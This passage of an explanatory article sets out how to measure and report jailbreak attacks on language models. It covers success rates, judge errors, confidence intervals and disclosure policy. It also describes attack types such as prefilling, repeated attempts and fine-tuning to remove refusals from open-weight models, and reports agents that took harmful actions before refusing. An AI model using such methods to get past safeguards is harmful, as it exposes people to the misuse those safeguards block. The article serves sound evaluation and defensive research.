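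Ranking models is a different task, because a fair ranking needs the same effort against every model. Nasr and colleagues warn that their success rates are not comparable between defences, since they used different attacks and benchmarks. An adaptive attack can make one model look worse because the tester spent longer on it. A standard set of attacks avoids this but favours models whose developers trained against that set. Giving testers an equal budget to tailor attacks to each model is a better method, though it costs more. The attacks must also be moderately strong, because testers cannot reliably rank models that all score close to 0% or 100%. For those models, the cost of a successful attack is more informative than the success rate.

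A decision to release weights depends mainly on what people could do with the model after removing its refusals, and on how much that adds to what they can already do with existing models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) take this view in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI (also called Zhipu AI), the developer of GLM-5.3. They recommend acting at lower levels of dangerous capability for open models than for closed ones, because developers cannot centrally control an open model after release, so the same capability is more likely to be misused unchecked.

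Tse and colleagues also expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups, because modifying and running such models takes considerable computing power and expertise. Running them does require both, but the estimated $1,200 cost of removing GLM-5.3's refusals suggests that modification is a small obstacle. According to the framework itself, one person can make an altered version and share it with many others.

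Testers still need strong attacks to inform a release decision, but those attacks should target the weights. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning was an adaptive attack with a budget far beyond anything in the prompt-based studies, and a weaker attack would have led testers to underestimate what gpt-oss could do. Refusal rates are still relevant to casual misuse by people who wouldn't alter a model or look for an altered copy. Testers should rely little on them when estimating the worst a determined attacker could do, especially since attackers can keep improving their methods as long as copies of the weights exist.

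## What should a report of an attack evaluation contain?

A report of an attack evaluation should describe what the attacker did and give the attack success rate (ASR), its uncertainty, and the rate at which the same requests succeed without the attack. Many papers leave some of this out. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that definitions of ASR were often ambiguous and that the published code often omitted the calculation. They had to run new experiments for their own case study because the existing logs were not detailed enough.

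They make four recommendations for anyone publishing rates that others might compare:

1. Define what the rate measures, for example with a threat model.
2. Choose quantities that would support the intended comparison.
3. Check that complying with each request would really meet the definition of harm.
4. Report the judge's errors separately for each model and attack, and correct the rates if those errors differ significantly.

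These recommendations keep a comparison valid. To repeat the experiment or apply its result to another attacker, readers also need practical details about the model, the attack and the model's answers.

### The criterion, the attacker and the requests

A report should first state what counts as a successful attack, because nobody can assess a judge's accuracy without knowing what the judge should detect. Success is harder to define for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test in which the evaluation company Arena gave 735 dangerous requests to 15 open-weight models in a sandbox with no internet access. In 29.5% of cases, the model eventually refused but had already taken an action. A tester who looked only at the final message would count those cases as refusals.

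The threat model should include the access that each attack needs. Struppek and colleagues list this access alongside the attacker's time in their test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Their prefilling attack required control over the user's prompt, the system message and the start of the answer. Readers need this list to judge whether the attack would also work on a hosted copy of the model. A report should also mention options available to the attacker that the tester did not try, such as editing the weights.

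Evaluations that share a benchmark's name can differ in their requests and in how they test the model. Mazeika and colleagues used attacks in their HarmBench evaluation, but Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard reports HarmBench results from requests sent without an attack, and it uses a different classifier. A model's scores on the two versions therefore measure different things. Researchers should state which requests they used, which they removed, and who checked the rest.

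### The exact model

A report should give the target model's exact release, not just "Llama" or "Kimi", and the precision of its parameters. Many people run compressed copies, which store each parameter with fewer bits to save memory. This changes the model's probabilities slightly and could turn some refusals into answers. The report should also give the chat template, the markers and formatting that separate the user's text from the model's, because refusal training uses a particular template. Beyer and colleagues found that researchers do not standardise these settings and often fail to report them clearly, so others spend considerable effort reconstructing the original set-up. The report should also state the reasoning setting, which can matter more than the choice of attack, as the prefilling tests on gpt-oss-120b showed.

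Testers who use a hosted copy of an open-weight model may also be measuring the host's filters. Anzen Research published a small independent audit of Kimi K3 in August 2026 and warned that some of the refusal figures partly reflect the provider's behaviour. It tested two configurations and published its logs and settings, so readers can see which configuration produced each figure.

### Attempts, baselines and tuning

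A report should state the number of attempts per request and give the one-shot and best-of-k success rates together, since many attempts can make a weak attack look strong. Arena reports both rates for its 15 models, which complied in about 15% of individual runs on average but complied at least once in five runs for 28.8% of requests.

A report should state the stopping rule along with the number of attempts. Suppose an attacker stops after a success or after ten failures, and one request always succeeds while another never does. The log then contains one success in 11 attempts, or 9%, although the average chance of success across the two requests is 50%, because the hard request contributed ten times as many attempts. Running the full number of attempts on every request, even after a success, avoids this problem and lets readers calculate the best-of-k rate for any smaller k.

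The evaluation should include as many direct requests as attack attempts, to serve as a baseline. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, recommends running every test both with and without the attack. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* gives both rates together in its summary. Without the rate for direct requests, readers could not tell whether the prefill had overcome the model's refusals or the model had barely refused at all.

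Researchers should also report how much they tuned each attack, including how many versions they tried, which requests they used to choose between them, and how many hours they spent. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a new attack did better only because its inventors spent more time tuning it than the older one. A plot of success rate against resources used also shows how quickly an attack works and whether more effort would help, which a single success rate can't show.

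When researchers test several attacks, an overall average can hide the one that works. Cisco recommends publishing success rates for each type of attack with every model release, and reviewing a model manually if its rates under two testing regimes differ by more than 15 percentage points. That threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and random error alone could produce such a gap in a small test.

### The judge, the answers and the logs

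Researchers should have people label a sample of answers from every combination of model and attack, and publish the judge's two error rates for each combination. MLCommons reached the same conclusion while building its own tests, because a judge could have high overall accuracy and still do badly on a particular attack. Judges' error rates may also vary with the length of the answer. Chouldechova and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation for HarmBench's finding that success rates fall as answers get longer, so a report should also give the limit on answer length.

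A report should include both the success rate and a measure of usefulness, such as accuracy on harmless questions with and without the attack, because a model can comply and still give a bad answer.

Finally, the logs should contain one row per attempt, with an identifier for the request, the random seed, the number of tokens and the judge's verdict. Readers can then change the number of attempts, remove doubtful requests or compare two attacks on the same requests, which they can't do with only a table of averages. To try a new judge, they also need the model's answers, which researchers may have good reason to withhold.

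### How uncertain is the rate?

If an attack succeeds on a share *a* of n requests, with one attempt at each, the usual 95% confidence interval is

a ± 1.96 × √[a(1 − a) / n].

For a success rate of 95% on ClearHarm's 179 requests, this gives about ±3 percentage points. The Wilson interval, which works better near 0% and 100%, gives a range of 91% to 97%. Another attack that scored 93% on the same set might therefore be just as good.

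The simple formula breaks down when there are no successes, because it gives an interval of ±0. A better approach is to look for the highest true rate that could plausibly produce 179 failures in a row. Solving

(1 − a)¹⁷⁹ = 0.05

gives a rate of about 1.7%. A quick approximation is 3/n. "No successful attacks in 179 requests" is therefore compatible with an attack that works once in 60 requests, which would matter to someone defending against thousands of attempts.

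When two attacks are tested on the same requests, publishing the result for each request makes the comparison more precise and can settle one that the totals leave open. Suppose attack A succeeds on 170 of the 179 requests and attack B on 161, a lead of 5 points for A. Readers who know only these totals have to treat the two results as separate samples, and the 95% interval for the lead is about 5 ± 5.4 points, which includes zero. But suppose the logs show that 11 requests succeeded only with A and two only with B. The uncertainty now comes from those 13 requests, and the interval shrinks to 5 ± 3.9 points, which excludes zero.

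Repeated attempts at one request are not independent evidence about the model. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the most compliant model in Arena's test, complied in 44.2% of runs. If each run had independently had a 44.2% chance of compliance, the model would have complied at least once in five runs on about 95% of the requests (1 − 0.558⁵). 凤凰网科技 reports that it did so on 68.3%. The model must have been likely to comply with some requests and very unlikely to comply with others.

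With m attempts at each of n requests, the variance of the average success rate is

[a(1 − a) / (n × m)] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same request. Arena's test had 735 × 5 = 3,675 runs per model. If ρ were 0, every run would count as separate evidence and MiniMax's 44.2% would have a margin of ±1.6 points. If ρ were 1, the four repeats would add nothing and the margin would be ±3.6 points. Assuming that the chance of success varies across requests according to a beta distribution, as Feng and colleagues did, the two published rates imply a ρ of about 0.5 and a margin of about ±2.8 points.

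Researchers can avoid estimating ρ by calculating a success rate for each request and basing the interval on how much those rates vary. To narrow the interval, they should usually add requests before they add attempts, because the variance cannot fall below ρa(1 − a)/n, however large m becomes.

All of these intervals treat the requests as a random sample from a larger population. People wrote most of the standard sets by hand, so this is a convenient assumption at best. The intervals also leave out the judge's errors, so a report that gives only a confidence interval may omit the larger source of error.

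### Rewriting a one-line claim

Suppose, as an invented example, that a paper claims "our attack reaches 90%" on an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. A full report would first state the test conditions.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | March 2026 release, run locally at 16-bit precision with the developer's chat template, no system message, and reasoning on |
| Attacker | Runs the downloaded model and sends prompts, but does not edit the weights |
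| Success | The answer gives specific help with the harmful goal, in either the reasoning or the final answer |
| Requests | 200 requests about weapons and cybercrime, after two reviewers removed 14 that the developer's policy allows |
| Attack | One fixed template, chosen from 12 candidates using 50 other requests, in two days of work |
| Attempts | Ten per request at a temperature of 0.7, continuing after any success |
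| Judge | A general model with a published rubric. In a hand-labelled sample, it caught 95% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless answers to the attack and 1% of harmless answers to plain requests |
| Cost | About 1,000 tokens, or 64 TFLOPs, per attempt, without the judge |
| Usefulness | 74% accuracy on harmless technical questions with the template, 78% without it |

The results would then include the plain requests, with 95% intervals in brackets.

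| Measure | Plain request | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot ASR, averaged over ten attempts | 4% (3–5%) | 41% (37–45%) |
| Best-of-10 ASR, according to the judge | 22% (17–28%) | 90% (85–93%) |
| Best-of-10 ASR, confirmed by a person | 15% (11–21%) | 84% (78–88%) |

The original 90% is a best-of-10 rate. Correcting for the judge's errors barely changes the one-shot rate, which goes from 41% to (0.41 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or 40%. The errors matter more over ten attempts, because a judge with a 5% false-positive rate has a 40% chance of flagging at least one of ten harmless answers. Some of the 180 successes were therefore probably false. In this example, a person read the flagged answers to each request until they found a harmful one, and confirmed 168 of the 180 successes.

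A plot of the judged success rate against computing would show that the rate rose from 41% after one attempt to 59% after two, 80% after five and 90% after ten. Going from five attempts to ten doubled the computing per request, from 320 to 640 TFLOPs, and added only ten percentage points.

The paper's one-line claim could then become:

> With ten attempts per request, the template drew a confirmed harmful answer to 84% of 200 requests (95% interval 78–88%), compared with 15% for plain requests. With one attempt, it succeeded about 40% of the time.

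This is still short enough for an abstract. It is also less impressive than 90%, which may be one reason researchers do not always write it this way.

### What public evaluations disclose

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index that combines five evaluations, one of which tests whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. The article explains that Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, to simulate what a motivated person could do with each. It also states which harms the index omits, such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement.

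The index combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, giving refusals more weight, but a combined score can't replace an ASR. Suppose the weights were two thirds and one third. A model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 60% of harmless ones would score 80, and so would a model with rates of 75% and 90%. The second model would comply with harmful requests two and a half times as often. Readers comparing attacks or refusals need the separate rates.

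One component of the index comes from FORTRESS, a Scale AI benchmark that pairs every harmful request with a harmless one and gives each request its own scoring rubric. Specific rubrics make the success criterion much easier to inspect than a general instruction to look for harm.

The UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessment of Kimi K3, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests capability and discloses different things. It gives the number of tasks, the number of attempts, the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt on a simulated network, and 95% intervals in its charts. It also explains that Kimi K3's overall score has a wider interval than other models' scores because it is based on one benchmark of 41 tasks. The testers switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure what those models could do at their best.

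Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate between 2% and 40% by the Wilson method. Average progress is more informative. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the most capable US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of software exploit in 41 tasks, but its true rate could still be as high as about 7%.

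The assessment's only finding on refusals is that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. This shows that the safeguards could fail, but without a success rate, readers cannot rank Kimi K3's refusals against another model's.

Other testers state the limits of their figures explicitly. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point asked 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, each question once, without a jailbreak. It tells readers to treat every figure as a lower bound, so few readers would mistake the figures for estimates of what a determined attacker could achieve.

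Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the unit of measurement beside its results, which matters because Gray Swan counts successes in its competitions differently from most papers. In one set of figures, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 157,308 of those attempts (2.8%) broke a model. About 26% of the people (1,179) succeeded at least once. Neither percentage is the share of harmful requests that succeeded. The rate per attempt also depends on how long people persist with difficult targets, as in the example of the two requests above.

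### What to withhold

A complete report of a jailbreak could serve as instructions for using it. Researchers can usually publish the type of attack, the access it needs, its cost and the verdict on each attempt. Publishing the exact prompts, the prefilled text, the harmful answers or any altered weights carries more risk.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) propose a similar division. They argue that confidentiality agreements should cover full prompts and harmful outputs but let researchers describe their work at a high level once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. They also want researchers to be free to tell governments and other affected developers about jailbreaks. Some current agreements are much stricter. Anthropic's bounty programme for biological and other weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants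 from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent. Under agreements like this, the published evidence includes only the successful attacks that companies allow people to describe.

The proposed waiting period suits hosted models better than open-weight ones, because the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. Waiting still gives hosting companies time to add filters and the developer time to train a more resistant successor, but a researcher may reasonably decide never to publish the exact prompt.

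If a report withholds the attack prompt, other researchers can still use detailed logs to recalculate the success rates, redo the confidence intervals and compare attacks request by request. But they cannot confirm that the attack works, and without the model's answers they cannot tell whether the judge was right. A researcher can publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt, a short code that anyone who later receives the prompt can use to confirm that it hasn't changed, but the hash does not show that the reported success rate was correct.

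Keeping the requests secret has a similar drawback. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which makes its scores harder for developers to inflate. But Chouldechova and colleagues could check one benchmark's "harmful" requests only because all 160 were public, and they found that many were acceptable. FORTRESS has both public and private prompts, which is a sensible compromise if the public ones are representative.

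A severity grade can convey how serious a withheld attack is. Anthropic published an early draft of a grading framework in July 2026. In November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to deploy. An ASR measures at most part of how widely a jailbreak works. But a grade's credibility depends on who assigns it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers currently grade reports about their own models, often using rubrics that outsiders cannot see.

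For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse, modelled on the centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. It would receive jailbreaks, grade them by a common standard, notify every affected developer and publish statistics on how frequent and severe they are. If it also reran the attacks, it could confirm their success rates without publishing the prompts. Until such a clearinghouse exists, researchers who withhold an attack can ask another team to rerun it privately and report that team's rate beside their own.
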